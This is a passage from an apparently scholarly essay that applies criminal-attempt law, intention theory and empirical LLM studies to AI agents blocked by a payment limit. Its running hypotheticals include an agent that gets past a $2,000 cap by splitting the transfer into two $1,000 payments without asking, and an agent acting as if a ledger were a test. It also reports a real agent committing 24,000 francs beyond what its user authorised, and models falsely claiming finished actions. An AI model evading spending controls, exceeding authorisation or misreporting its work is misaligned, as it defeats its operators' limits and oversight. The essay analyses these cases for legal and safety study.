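Under *Shivpuri*, the agent on the pretend ledger attempted to exceed the limit if it meant to and believed the ledger was real. So did the agent in the silent failure. The real-ledger case reverses the bolster example, as if a man stabbed his enemy believing he was stabbing a bolster. That agent moved the company's money without attempting to, so a court would have to ask instead whether it had been reckless or negligent. If the company had quietly raised its limit to $5,000, the case would resemble the lace example, and an agent that thought it was breaking the old limit would have broken no limit. Someone testing the agent's safety might still worry about this case as much as the others.

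Lord Bridge's argument has a drawback when we apply it to software. He did not need the act to be objectively guilty because he could assume that the man with the knife had a definite belief about what the bolster was. If there is no fact about what an agent took the ledger to be, only an innocent act is left under his reasoning.

### Attempts that endanger no one

German law reaches similar results under different rules. Under sections 22 to 24 of the German Penal Code, a person attempts an offence only if he has taken a direct step towards it, judged by his own plan for committing it. Buying the tools is usually too early. Attempts at serious crimes with a minimum sentence of a year or more are always punishable, while attempts at lesser offences are punishable only where the code expressly provides for it.

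The German code also punishes "unfit" attempts, which could never have succeeded, such as pulling the trigger of an unloaded gun or trying to kill a corpse, even if they put nobody in danger. If no reasonable person would have expected the attempt to work, the court may reduce the sentence or impose none. Japanese law goes further and treats a murder attempted by ritual curse as an impossible crime, which does not count as an attempt. German law also does not punish someone who wrongly believes that his lawful conduct is criminal, like the lace smuggler.

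German scholars disagree about why the state should punish harmless attempts. Danger can't be the reason, since the criminal code covers attempts that create none. A person may deserve punishment for deciding to break the law, but then it is unclear why he must also take a step toward the crime. Most scholars combine the two ideas and hold that a visible attempt to break the law weakens public trust in the legal order. This reason applies poorly to an AI agent that nobody outside a test laboratory is watching.

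German law also accepts a weaker intention, in which the person saw that the crime might result and accepted this. English and US courts generally require a more direct intention. Suppose the agent writes, "This may be over the limit, but I'll go ahead", and makes the call. If we take the sentence at face value, a German court could find an attempt, while an English court might say that the agent was only taking a risk.

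The pretend ledger case would count as an unfit attempt. How convincing the simulation was could affect the sentence. It also affects the verdict, which it rarely does for people, because a crude simulation is a reason to doubt that the agent believed the ledger was real.

### Stopping because of a block

Legal systems differ in how they treat people who start a crime and then give it up. In England, someone who changes his mind after going beyond preparation is still guilty of an attempt, though the judge may shorten the sentence. In Germany, a person who stops voluntarily is not punished for the attempt. Nor is someone who makes an earnest effort to prevent the crime, even if the crime would have failed anyway. Many US jurisdictions recognise no such defence, and the rest generally require the defendant to have given up completely and voluntarily.

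Under the Model Penal Code, giving up is not voluntary if the person stops because he has discovered that the crime is harder than he thought, or that he is more likely to get caught. It is not complete if he is only waiting for a better moment or moving on to a similar target. *Attempts and Renunciations* (2015) argues for a full defence that would also cover people who stop for non-moral reasons. They might still face punishment for the risk they had created, but generally a lighter one.

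An agent that stops only because a tool refused has therefore not abandoned anything. A burglar who goes home because he can't open the safe has failed, and we wouldn't praise him for reconsidering. The agent in the silent failure hasn't abandoned anything either, because it thinks it has finished, and neither has an agent whose run the harness cut off.

The case is different if the agent could have carried on. After the refusal, the agent whose call was rejected could have split the payment in two. If it saw this option and asked the user instead, it gave up something it could have done, even though it had already made one failed attempt. If it never thought of splitting the payment, it got stuck. The tool calls are the same in both cases, so an investigator would need the agent's written reasoning to tell them apart. The workaround agent, which made two smaller payments in place of one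 large one, plainly did not abandon its goal.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) use an experiment on blocked agents to connect this kind of persistence with legal intent. They asked an agent to build a working web server with a login system, and introduced four kinds of failure as it worked: missing packages, denied file permissions, occupied network ports and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent almost never just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal. When it gave up, it said that the environment had prevented it from finishing, and in some of those trials it had written complete code that it could not run. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs were then useless and it had to start again with a different approach.

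Gervais and Nay note that courts treat persistence in the face of obstacles as evidence of purpose, and that impossibility need not cancel an intention. But the rule on impossibility applies only once someone has established an intention, and persistence is weaker evidence of one in an AI agent than in a person. The model normally receives the original request again at each step, so an agent can stay on its task even if nothing in it has retained the goal. The experiment is also unusual because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed it, ran it and first evaluated the results, with little human steering.

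### Yaffe and Duff on what an attempt is

Two philosophers of criminal law disagree about what makes these failures attempts, which matters when an agent's intentions are in doubt. Gideon Yaffe, in *Attempts* (2010), holds that trying to commit a crime means having an intention that commits you to everything the crime involves, and being guided by that commitment. He uses "commitment" in roughly the sense of Michael Bratman's theory of planning. To check whether someone was trying, Yaffe asks whether the person would have completed the crime if they had kept the ability and the opportunity and had not changed their mind. Lee Kong, for example, would have hit the policeman if the policeman had stayed where he was.

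Antony Duff, in *Criminal Attempts* (1996), objects to theories that locate the whole wrong in the person's mind and treat what follows as chance. He holds that actions are things we do in the world, and that an attempted crime is a failed attack on someone. Intention still matters, because an attack, unlike an accident, is directed at someone. But the conduct must also connect with the world in the right way. A man who sticks pins into a doll to kill his neighbour is hardly attacking anybody, even though he may be entirely sincere.

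Duff also tests intention by asking whether the person would regard the action as a failure if a given result did not come about. Mrs Ryan would not have felt cheated to learn that her recorder was honestly obtained, so by this test she did not intend to get stolen goods. By the same test, Shivpuri did intend to deal in drugs, because his plan made no sense if the substance was only snuff.

Suppose an agent makes the $2,000 call without being committed to anything. On Yaffe's account, it did not attempt to exceed the limit, because no commitment guided the call, even though it looks like an attempt from outside. His counterfactual check can mislead here. Engineers could rerun the rejected call with the limit removed and see the payment go through, but an ordinary scheduled payment would pass the same check. Passing shows that the payment system works when nothing blocks it. The check is useful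 for people because we already assume they have intentions and only want to know which ones.

On Duff's account, an agent could attack something without a lasting commitment, because an aim that guides the call and disappears a moment later can be enough. Duff also has a reason to treat a call to a live bank differently from the same call to a pretend ledger, which could not have touched the company's money. But if the agent had no aim at all, Duff, like Yaffe, would have no attempt to condemn, and the law would need to deal with the dangerous event in some other way.

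### Whether the result should affect blame

Suppose two people shoot at their enemies with equal care and malice. One kills his enemy, and the other's bullet hits a bird that flies into its path. Most people blame the killer more, but it is hard to say why, because the bird had nothing to do with either person's character or choices. Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck" made this problem famous. We ordinarily think people deserve blame only for what they control, yet we blame them for results that depend partly on chance.

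Sentencing rules reflect the disagreement. Under the 1981 Act, a failed attempt generally carries the same maximum penalty as the completed crime, though a life sentence is mandatory for murder but only the maximum for attempted murder. The Model Penal Code also grades most attempts at the same level as the completed crime, but it grades attempts at the most serious felonies one level lower. Many jurisdictions give lighter sentences for attempts at any crime.

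People who think that results should count can point out that the killer is responsible for a death and the other shooter is not. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something about the death that a bystander doesn't, and we would think less of him if he didn't. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that he is more to blame than any other careful driver, because having to face the child's parents doesn't make him guilty.

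David Lewis suggested a way to make sense of punishing failed attempts more lightly than successful ones. In his example, a court sentences everyone who attempts murder to a lottery, in which the chance of the severe penalty equals the risk he imposed on his victim. This might be strange, but it isn't obviously unjust, since equally guilty people face equal odds. Lewis argued that our present practice amounts to such a lottery, decided by whether the victim dies. He was not sure that this made the practice just, and it doesn't show that someone who kills is a worse person than someone who tries and fails.

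In the payment cases, whether the outcome matters depends on what we want to know. The agent in the silent failure did just what it would have done if the tool had worked, so anyone predicting its behaviour should ignore the fact that the money didn't move, although the company's accountant still needs to consider it.

Ordinary people may not judge machines the way criminal courts judge defendants. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compares people's judgments of humans and machines in more than eighty scenarios. Each participant read a version in which either a person or a machine had acted, and rated, among other things, how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and whoever is in charge can either save half the people for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success.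 When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants judged an algorithm more harshly than a politician who had taken the same gamble. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

If this holds for AI agents, the public will judge the payment cases in nearly the opposite way to the House of Lords. People would mind little about the pretend ledger, where no money moved, and be angry about the real one, where the agent thought it was in a simulation. But the participants read short stories about machines, written before today's agents existed. People who can read an agent's plan in fluent first-person English might well start judging the agent by what it seems to have intended.

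### Legal proposals for agents without intentions

Some lawyers would rather not ask what an AI agent intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by having software do what their employees used to do. Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies that courts already use for people and corporations. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

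Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law usually considers people's state of mind before punishing them. If speakers were liable for every false or threatening remark regardless of what they meant, many would keep quiet about things worth saying. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply a subjective standard to it. This argument is less persuasive for the people behind the program, who can be frightened out of building something useful, although a requirement of reasonable care leaves them more room than strict liability would.

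Their approach works best when something has gone wrong. In the real-ledger case, a foreseeable result of the payment call is that the supplier receives $2,000, so a court could treat the agent as having intended that result, whatever the agent believed about the ledger. The presumption is much less useful when a plan is blocked. If the software always refuses a call, the foreseeable consequence is a refusal, and it would be silly to conclude that the agent intended to be refused. Under a standard of reasonable care, the refusal may even count in the company's favour, because the company had installed a limit and it worked.

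Gervais and Nay agree that responsibility should stay with people, but they would let courts describe an agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, such as deciding whether a contract binds the company that deployed the agent. They would not extend this to criminal guilt, because punishment presupposes someone it makes sense to blame. They value their experiment more as a warning to deployers. Once a company knows that its agents keep looking for ways around obstacles, it can't easily claim that a workaround surprised it, and releasing such an agent into a risky setting without safeguards begins to look reckless.

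O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose instead that developers design agents to obey human laws. They are concerned about actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans". Whether a human who made the $2,000 call would have committed an attempt depends on what the human had in mind. To apply this comparison to an agent, we still have to decide what to use in place of that mental state.

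The most detailed proposal concerns tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, borrows from Bratman's account of shared plans, without claiming that an AI system really shares one. Yao proposes that courts look for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. One example, taken from a newspaper report, is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay the fee, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

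Yao distinguishes using AI as a pure tool, where the human controls each step, from collaborative planning and from "autonomous drift", in which the agent pursues an aim that no human gave it. To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the record:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Can the court trace a path from that objective to the harmful step through the agent's declared subgoals or its tool calls?
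3. Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects other people, without asking for confirmation?

The Davos sponsorship was a means to the user's own end, so it counts as collaboration that went wrong rather than drift. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and lets him choose the method. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would tend to fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could commit so much money without a spending cap or a request for approval. If the user had knowingly given the agent that power, he would share the blame. In a case of drift, the developer would be liable for a defective design.

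A court would treat the workaround much like Davos. The user wanted the supplier paid, and the agent split the payment into two of $1,000 to do that, but it didn't ask anyone first. The court would not need to determine whether the agent meant to evade the rule.

Yao would also impose a "Reasonable Agent" standard requiring developers to build in confirmation before high-risk actions, honest signals of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still doing what the user wants, and records that nobody can alter undetected. If a company controls the records and has lost them or kept only the parts that favor it, a court could hold this against the company. This is a sensible incentive to keep complete records, since the injured person will rarely have their own.

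Yao's interaction log includes the agent's intermediate reasoning as well as its tool calls, so it mixes what the harness recorded with what the model wrote. The declared subgoals may form a neat chain because the agent followed them, or only because the model writes neat explanations. A court could give more weight to the tool calls, but these alone often won't show whether a harmful step was a means to the user's goal or the start of something else.

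Tort law also offers little help with plans that fail completely. Yao's framework applies once an agent has caused harm. If the software refuses a payment, nobody has a loss to claim for, however clearly the agent was trying to get around the limit.

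## Intention as commitment to a plan

Splitting a payment in two is a means to an earlier end only if the agent still has that end when it makes the calls. Yaffe and Yao both draw on Michael Bratman's account of how people hold on to an end over time. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans and argues that they are a distinct state of mind that we can't reduce to desires and beliefs. He begins with decisions about the future, when there is no movement yet. Earlier philosophers often began with the action itself. When someone raises an arm to signal for a cab, for example, the intention can seem to be just a desire for a cab and a belief that a raised arm will attract one, connected to the movement in the right way.

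### What settling on a plan does

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people plan ahead rather than decide everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when they need to act. People also have to coordinate their activities with each other and with their own other plans.

His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has settled on the flight, he stops weighing whether to go, but he has to work out how to get to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out and compares only a cab and a bus. If he decides to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.

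A person who has made a plan also tends not to reconsider it. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given one's present beliefs, which does not bind a person whose beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this makes intentions too easy to drop. He agrees that someone who comes to believe he can't do what he intended has to reconsider, because it is irrational to intend something while believing it impossible. But someone who only finds one more reason in favour of his plan need not reconsider it.

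The harder cases lie in between. Suppose someone arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. If he thought it through again, he might choose a piano concert instead, but rethinking would take time and could upset other plans. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped on reflection. Bratman thinks the person should reconsider if a change would obviously be worth the trouble.

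Philosophers disagree about whether intentions ought to persist in this way. *In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention* places Bratman and Tenenbaum at opposite extremes. Bratman holds that it is irrational to abandon an intention except for an alternative that one's reasons support better. Tenenbaum denies that there is any requirement to persist. If Tenenbaum is right, an agent that gave up after one refusal need not have been irrational, and giving up is weaker evidence that it never intended to pay.

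### After a refusal

Suppose the agent in the rejected call had settled on getting $2,000 to the supplier. After the refusal, it knows that one means has failed, but it still has the end, so it has to work out another means, as in Bratman's airport example. It could ask a manager to approve the payment or ask the user what to do. Either would count as pursuing the end, so a committed agent doesn't have to go around the refusal.

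If the agent also intends to respect the company's limit, that intention should rule out some of the means, as the meeting with the friend ruled out the limousine. It should rule out splitting the payment if the agent takes the limit to apply to the total. The agent that used the workaround may not have intended to respect the limit, or it may have thought that the limit applied to each transfer separately.

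The agent may also drop the goal for a reason, for instance because the user has cancelled the order or the limit turns out to have no exceptions. It could still have been committed until then. Its commitment is more doubtful if it writes "I will pay the supplier", receives the refusal and moves on to its next task without trying anything else or mentioning that the supplier is still unpaid.

That behaviour would be less odd in an agent that merely wanted to pay. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that he can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today without being irrational, even if he knows he can't do both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because he couldn't fit them into a single plan that he believes he can carry out. His video-game argument relies on the same demand for consistency.

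It would also be less odd if the agent's sentence were a prediction, closer to the detective's record in Anscombe's example than to the shopper's list. Someone who predicts that he will miss his flight doesn't look for ways to miss it, and if he catches it, his prediction was wrong.

The plan-only agent could not rationally have intended to pay if it knew it had no payment tool and no way to get one. If it didn't know this, it may have intended to pay without having worked out how, and we would then expect it to start looking for a way.

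### A definition in symbols

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned much of Bratman's theory into logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), describe how committed an agent is by stating the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, writes out in full. For an agent x and a state of affairs p:

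$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv{} & \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\;p) \\
& \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x,\neg p) \\
& \wedge\ \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\;p)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line means that x has the goal that p, which is false now, will be true later. The next line means that x believes p is false. The last line means that x can drop the goal only after coming to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. The square stands for "always, from now on".

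Cohen and Levesque define an intention to perform an action as a kind of persistent goal in which the agent is committed to having done the action right after believing that it was about to do it. This excludes accidents, such as a wave throwing Davidson's officer against the firing button.

The last line of the definition is about the agent's future, so we can't check it just by examining the agent's state of mind when it writes its plan. Creel points out that the agent may also misunderstand its own commitments. It could therefore say "I am committed to paying" sincerely and be wrong.

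To apply the definition to the payment cases, let p be "the supplier has received the $2,000", and assume that the agent has beliefs and goals in whatever sense the logic requires.

| Moment | Is p true? | What the agent believes | May it drop the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected call, after the refusal | No | p is false but still possible | No |
| Rejected call, if it decides no payment can succeed | No | p will never be true | Yes |
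| Silent failure, after the "ok" | No | p is true | Yes |
| Workaround, after the refusal | No | p is false but still possible | No |
| Workaround, after the first $1,000 | No | p is false but still possible | No |
| Workaround, after the second $1,000 | Yes | p is true | Yes |

If the agent still thinks after the rejected call that the supplier can get the money, but drops the goal anyway, it never had a persistent goal, whatever it wrote beforehand. If it decides that no payment can succeed, it can drop even a persistent goal, including when it is mistaken and a manager would have approved the payment.

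In the silent failure, the agent was committed to its goal and dropped it because the false "ok" led it to believe it had succeeded, which the definition allows. If it checks the balance the next day and finds that the money never moved, it will again believe that p is false. The definition doesn't restore the old goal, so the agent would have to adopt it again, as we would expect it to do if it still had its original reason for paying.

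Cohen and Levesque also assume that agents always know which basic actions they have performed. This holds if the basic action is making the call, since the agent knows it made one. If we treat paying as the basic action, the silent failure contradicts the assumption, because the agent believes it has paid when it hasn't. To represent the case, we therefore have to treat the payment as a result of the action.

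In the workaround, the agent keeps its goal after the refusal and changes its means. This description depends on how we state the goal. If p had been "the supplier has received $2,000 in a single payment", the refusal might have convinced the agent that p would never be true. It would then have dropped one goal and adopted another, while making the same calls. Duff's test may help us choose between the two descriptions of the goal, because we can ask whether the agent would have regarded two payments as a failure.

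The second $1,000 payment raises a technical problem that the computer scientist Munindar Singh noticed in a general form. A persistent goal has to be something the agent believes is false. After the first payment, the agent believes that it has just paid $1,000, so by this definition it can't intend to do that again straight away. Creel replies that an intention should include the action's purpose. Someone who jumps for a ledge and misses can intend to jump again, because this time the jump is supposed to bring the ledge within reach. Similarly, the agent intends the second payment as the one that brings the total to $2,000, which it knows hasn't happened yet.

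### A goal that nobody pursues

Singh's best-known objection is that a persistent goal can come true without anybody doing anything about it. The objection concerns Cohen and Levesque's theorem that an agent's persistent goal p will eventually be true if the agent is always right when it believes p and won't come to believe p impossible before it drops the goal.

The proof assumes that agents don't keep goals forever, so the agent must eventually drop the goal. It can do so only if it believes that p is true or that p will never be true, and we have excluded the second possibility. So it comes to believe p, and since it is always right about this, p is true.

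Singh applies the theorem to the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh could have this as a persistent goal, never conclude that it is impossible, and be able to recognise it if it happened. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither of them tries to get him there and Kohl never hears about the goal.

Creel accepts the objection. He drops the assumption that every goal eventually ends and adopts more limited assumptions instead. He also requires an intention to involve an expectation of success as well as a commitment, so persistence alone is not enough. In his version, agents act intentionally when they can form a plan to achieve their goals. This seems right for the plan-only case, where an agent could satisfy the original definition of a persistent goal indefinitely without looking for any way to pay.

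### Programs that store their intentions

Programmers were building agents around these ideas long before language models. One of these belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, was first used to detect faults on the NASA Space Shuttle. A typical BDI program has a store of beliefs, a library of plans that people wrote in advance, and a list of its current intentions. Each plan specifies a goal, when the plan applies, and the steps to take. When the program adopts a goal, it selects a plan that applies, adds it to the list of intentions, and carries it out step by step.

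Suppose such a program has the goal of paying the supplier, and its library has one plan for a direct transfer and another for asking a manager. If the software rejects the transfer, many BDI systems mark that plan as failed, keep the goal and try the other plan. If no plan is left, the goal fails too, and the failure passes up to any larger goal it served, such as closing the month's accounts. Other systems can drop a whole intention because one step has failed, as can happen in AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents.

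In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) developed a logic for agents of this kind that treats intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal. The logic distinguishes an action that succeeds, one that fails and one never attempted. Rao and Georgeff remark that a successful bank robbery, a failed one and no attempt at all have different consequences. An agent that intends a basic action will perform it, but the environment determines whether it succeeds. The agent is aware that it has acted but does not necessarily know whether the action worked. This describes the agent in the silent failure better than Cohen and Levesque's assumption does.

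Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strategies for keeping an intention:

- A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

A blind agent keeps its intention even if the refusal convinces it that no payment can succeed. A single-minded agent drops the intention in that case, and so does an open-minded agent, because in this logic an agent can't have a goal that it believes is impossible. If the user cancels the order while payment is still possible, the open-minded agent can give up the goal and stop, but the single-minded agent carries on. Developers could also combine the strategies, for instance by making an agent open-minded about its ends but single-minded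 about the means it has chosen.

None of these strategies protects an agent from a false "ok", because each lets it stop once it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intended. To prove that the agent actually achieves it, they also have to assume that its beliefs are true. They admit that these results don't depend on the agent acting intentionally, which is much the same weakness that Singh exposed with Kohl and Everest.

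Bratman suggests that a designer may be freer to build stubbornness into a program than a person is to adopt it. He discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant but non-lethal toxin the next afternoon. You will know whether you have the money before it is time to drink, so by then you will have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to form the intention. Edward McClennen argues that you should adopt a policy of sticking to such plans, since people with that policy get the money. Bratman doubts that a reflective person could follow the policy when drinking is obviously pointless, but a designer could build it into a program if it worked well overall. A program's persistence after a refusal may therefore come from a general rule that has little to do with its current goal.

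The important difference for an investigator is that a BDI program stores its intentions as data. After the refusal, someone could pause the program and see that it was trying to pay the supplier, which plan had failed and which plan it was going to try next. In the silent failure, the program might delete the intention when it receives the "ok", so the investigator would need a history of the stored intentions as well as the current ones.

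A BDI entry labelled "intention" is informative because the program uses it to choose its next step. The label alone is weak evidence, since a programmer could give that name to a variable the program never uses. Creel quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A BDI entry can meet much of that standard, since it helps predict what the program will do after a failure. An agent built on a language model may also keep a task list, but the harness runs the model's next call even if it does not match the list.

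### Observable marks of commitment

Without a stored intention to read, an investigator has to look for commitment in behaviour. One mark on its own is weak evidence, because a script that resends a request every minute is persistent too. The harness may also show the model the user's request at every step, so a tester should check whether the behaviour continues when the request is no longer in view. With those cautions, the theories suggest these tests:

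- After a refusal, the agent's next steps still help to get the supplier paid, and its choice of means varies with the obstacle.
- If the supplier's account number changes, the agent changes the rest of its plan to match, as a person who intends to hit a target adjusts when the target moves.
- The agent turns down options that conflict with its plan, such as a purchase that would leave too little in the account to pay the supplier.
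- The agent doesn't reopen the decision when it receives news that gives it no reason to, such as a second reminder that the invoice is due.
- The agent stops when it learns that the user has cancelled the order or that payment is impossible. Language-model agents may do badly on the latter, since those that Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10 percent of episodes.
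- If the agent learns that an "ok" was false, it returns to the payment without a new request from the user.

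## Whether language-model agents are committed to the plans they state

An investigator could run all of these tests and still hear that there was never anything for them to find. The objection is that the comparison with blocked people breaks down for language models, for the following reasons:

1. To say that a refusal stopped an agent from carrying out its plan is to say that the agent would otherwise have carried it out.
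2. The agent would have carried it out only if it was committed to the plan.
3. A language model's stated plan is one sample from many that it could have written, and nothing need hold the model to it.
4. So we have no grounds for saying that a refusal stopped a language-model agent from carrying out its plan.

If this is right, the plan-only agent's plan was nothing more than a sentence about paying. In the rejected call, the software refused a request, but the agent had no plan for it to block.

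### Whether the agent would have gone on

Step 1 matches how we talk about people. If a woman tells us a strike stopped her from flying to Rome, but we learn she had already decided to stay at home, we will say the strike didn't stop her.

How much the agent still had to do depends on when it was blocked. In the case of the rejected call, the agent had already done its part, and the harness and the bank would have done the rest. Without the limit, the payment would have gone through even if the agent had aimed at it only briefly. The plan-only agent still had to find the account number, choose a tool and make the call. The objection is therefore much more serious for a plan with ten steps left than for a call the agent has already made.

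Step 2 is doubtful because an agent could reliably do what it writes without being committed to it in Bratman's sense. Suppose engineers make a hundred copies of the plan-only run just after the agent writes its plan, add a payment tool to each and let them continue. If the agent pays in 97 of them, we can justifiably say that it would probably have paid in the original run if it had had the tool. But a committed agent also adapts its plan to obstacles and drops it only for a reason, so the success rate alone doesn't justify saying that it intended to pay.

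In practice, an investigator has one log and no copies, so they have to rely on what experiments show about models in general. Most of those experiments bear on step 3.

### The object in a game of twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known version of step 3. A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the same refusal, an agent might therefore write "I'll ask a manager" in one run and "I'll split the payment" in another.

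Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. A human player would pick something and stick to it, but they argue that the chatbot only produces answers consistent with those it has already given, without ever picking an object. They propose a check that works if the chatbot's interface can regenerate a reply. The player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on an object at the start.

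This doesn't yet show that agents aren't committed to the plans they state. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants can be entirely committed to the winner, so an agent can be committed to a plan even if another was just as likely. Commitment depends on whether the agent keeps to the plan after choosing it. A stated plan also differs from the object in the game because the agent has written it down, and the model receives that text again when it produces its next call. Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that a chatbot could similarly overcome the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue.

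Later experiments tested both situations. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate trials, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. A model that has settled on a number, and answers honestly, says yes to that number and no to the rest. Whatever its favourite numbers are, its chances of saying yes must then add up to one:

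$$
\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1
$$

The total was below 0.05 for eleven of the models. They said they had thought of a number, then denied nearly every possible number. A few totals were close to one, but that can be a coincidence. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and zero with thirty.

Huang and colleagues also played a longer game, with up to 250 questions about the size, weight or hardness of a secret object. GPT-4o answered about 75 questions on average before contradicting itself, and finished 13.5 percent of games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a fixed object, but their control suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they told the model at every step what the object was, and also gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games.

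*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which a model received ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript and therefore the same model state, so nothing could distinguish a run that had "chosen" option 3 from one that had "chosen" option 8. When the text instead told the model that its secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9 percent of its answer probability. When the model had actually made a choice of its own, its later preference followed that choice in about 99 percent of continuations. The paper warns that its result does not show that models cannot retain a hidden choice.

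There is also a proof that a secret can't stay fixed if the visible conversation is all that the model receives. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, write such a model's reply as

$$
y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)
$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $x_t$ is the latest message and $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the possible replies. Suppose the conversation fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses the letter T. The right reply is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the model's input is the same in both cases, so its chances of saying yes are the same too, and it can't be certain of answering correctly whichever word is the secret.

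The researchers tested this by letting a model host a game of hangman for four turns and then copying the conversation. In one copy they asked for the word, and in the others they asked about five words that fitted the game so far, including the one it had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and no other. Models that saw only the conversation passed in 2 to 12 percent of games. Models that could still see their private reasoning from earlier turns passed in 82 to 98 percent, and those with a short private memory that they rewrote every turn passed in 76 to 100 percent. But in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, one of the four models passed in only 18 percent of runs even with this memory.

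Whether a blocked agent's plan lasts into the next turn therefore depends on where the agent put it. If the agent in the rejected call reasons privately that it will ask a manager once the user returns, and the harness discards its reasoning at the end of the turn, the plan is lost. But if the agent writes the plan in a message or a task list, the model will read it again. Step 3 is most convincing for plans that nobody wrote down, which are not stated plans.

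### Promises that agents can't keep

An agent won't necessarily act on a plan that stays in the text. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines promises that resemble the plan-only case. If a chatbot with no scheduler writes "I'll remind you tomorrow", the promise is empty, because the model won't run again until the user sends another message.

Models received 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent, under different conditions. With no tools and no information about what the software could do, four small open models failed in 45.9 percent of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2 percent and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7 percent. The automatic checker was somewhat too strict, but even with the most lenient correction the failure rate was at least 31.5 percent. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent, mostly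 because it admitted that it couldn't help. That figure is less reliable because the same model also graded the responses.

A person can sincerely promise to come to dinner on Friday without knowing that the trains aren't running, and a model's empty promise may likewise be sincere. Ignorance may explain some of the models' failures, since failures in the small models fell to 25 percent when Tang and colleagues told the models that they ran only when the user wrote. If we assume that the models took in this information, the remaining failures are better evidence against commitment, because on Bratman's view it is irrational to intend something while believing it impossible.

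Another condition in the same study is close to adding a payment tool to the plan-only case. When the models had a scheduler, they usually used it. Excluding replies that were really requests for details, such as the time of the reminder, the models failed to make the tool call for 7.6 percent of the promises that needed one. Typically, the model writes that it will remind the user at nine but never creates the reminder. So an agent of this kind that promises a reminder it can't deliver would often have set one if it could. However, this is a comparison between groups of responses, and a model that sees a scheduler in its list of tools may write a different promise from the one it would have written without it.

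### Keeping a promise until the time comes

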